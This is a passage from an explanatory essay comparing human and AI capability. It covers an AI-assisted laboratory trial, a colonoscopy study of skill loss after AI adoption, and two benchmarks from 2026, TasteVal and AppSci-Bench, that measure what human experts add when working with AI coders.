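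If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages mean that four people with AI finished and five without it. The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because the difference would not have been significant even if ten people with AI had finished. It is evidence against a very large benefit for beginners, at least with the models of 2025. The AI could not do the laboratory work itself, so there was no score for AI alone. A trial of this kind can therefore test for augmentation but not for synergy.

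The result matters for the shape of the combined line in Nishio's graph, which assumes that people become more capable as their computers do. In the laboratory, the slow part may have been handling cells and equipment, which improved written advice would not necessarily speed up.

### When people lose practice

Using a machine can also change what people can do without it. Chess and Go players improved by studying engines between games, but they still had to find their own moves during play. People who use AI while they work may get less practice.

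The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. They analysed 1,443 examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

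A fall of six percentage points among experienced doctors is large enough to matter, but a few months is surprisingly fast for a loss of skill, and critics have proposed other explanations. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The total number of examinations also rose sharply after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Or they may have got used to the AI's help and paid less attention when it was off, in which case the skill might return quickly.

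The study is a good reason to look for the effect elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. If the effect is real, the unaided human line falls while the aided one rises. Machines would then pass unaided people sooner, even without improving any faster, because the human gain in the formula for the crossing date would be negative.

### Experts who come with an AI coder

Unaided human baselines are also becoming harder to obtain, because researchers increasingly let people use AI in the human part of a test. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow this in different ways.

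*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design machine learning experiments and interpret the results. The 24 human experts had experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks. The experts and the models described their experiments to the same AI coder, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which carried them out and reported back, so neither group wrote any code. The experts were not allowed to use AI to plan or interpret experiments.

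Each attempt could use a powerful graphics chip for up to 40 hours. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model had a *compute multiplier* of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it passed the expert baseline on this measure. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The comparison favours humans in one respect, because the human baseline is the best expert attempt at each task, while the model's figure averages all its runs. Other features favour the models. Each task gave them a quick, reliable score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Experts did not attempt that version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without the score.

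Because both sides had the same coder, the comparison mostly isolates the planning. It shows that a model can replace an expert as the planner. It doesn't show how well experts would do if they wrote their own code, or whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone, which is the question the objection about tools raises.

There are hints that an expert might add something. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. But a developer could presumably train a model to do this, just as programs learned to choose between chess engines.

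To compare models from different years, Jaffe and Sherburn had to place TasteVal's human experts on the same timeline, and they used the release date of Opus 4.8. With a better coding model, the same experts would probably have scored higher, which would have raised the human baseline.

### People with Claude against Claude alone

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what people add. Each task is to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices or handles airline bookings. The builder has to question a simulated customer, who reveals details only when asked. Two people attempted each of seven tasks, with about four hours per task, and could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The study compared their scores, which run from 0 to 1, with those of Opus 4.8 working alone.

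| Task | Two people with AI | Opus 4.8 alone, average |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Recording customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The better of the two people beat the model's average on six of the seven tasks. That comparison favours people, since it compares their best attempt with the model's typical one. On average overall, people with AI scored 0.58 and the model alone 0.54. Nearly all of the difference comes from checking invoices. On the other six tasks, both averaged 0.51.

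People therefore added little on average, and the data are too limited to show whether they added anything. On those six tasks, the two people's scores were typically about 0.19 apart, far more than the average difference between people and the model. People used Claude Code while the model used different software, which may account for part of the gap. The model's average also includes only successful builds. The newer Opus 5 has since scored 97% on invoices on its own, even with each invoice scored on the worst of three builds.

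People were clearly better at finding out what the customer wanted, uncovering 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5. Uncovering more requirements didn't always lead to a better product. Builds for which more requirements were uncovered scored higher overall, but mainly because stronger models were better at both asking and building. Among models of similar strength, the connection was weak.
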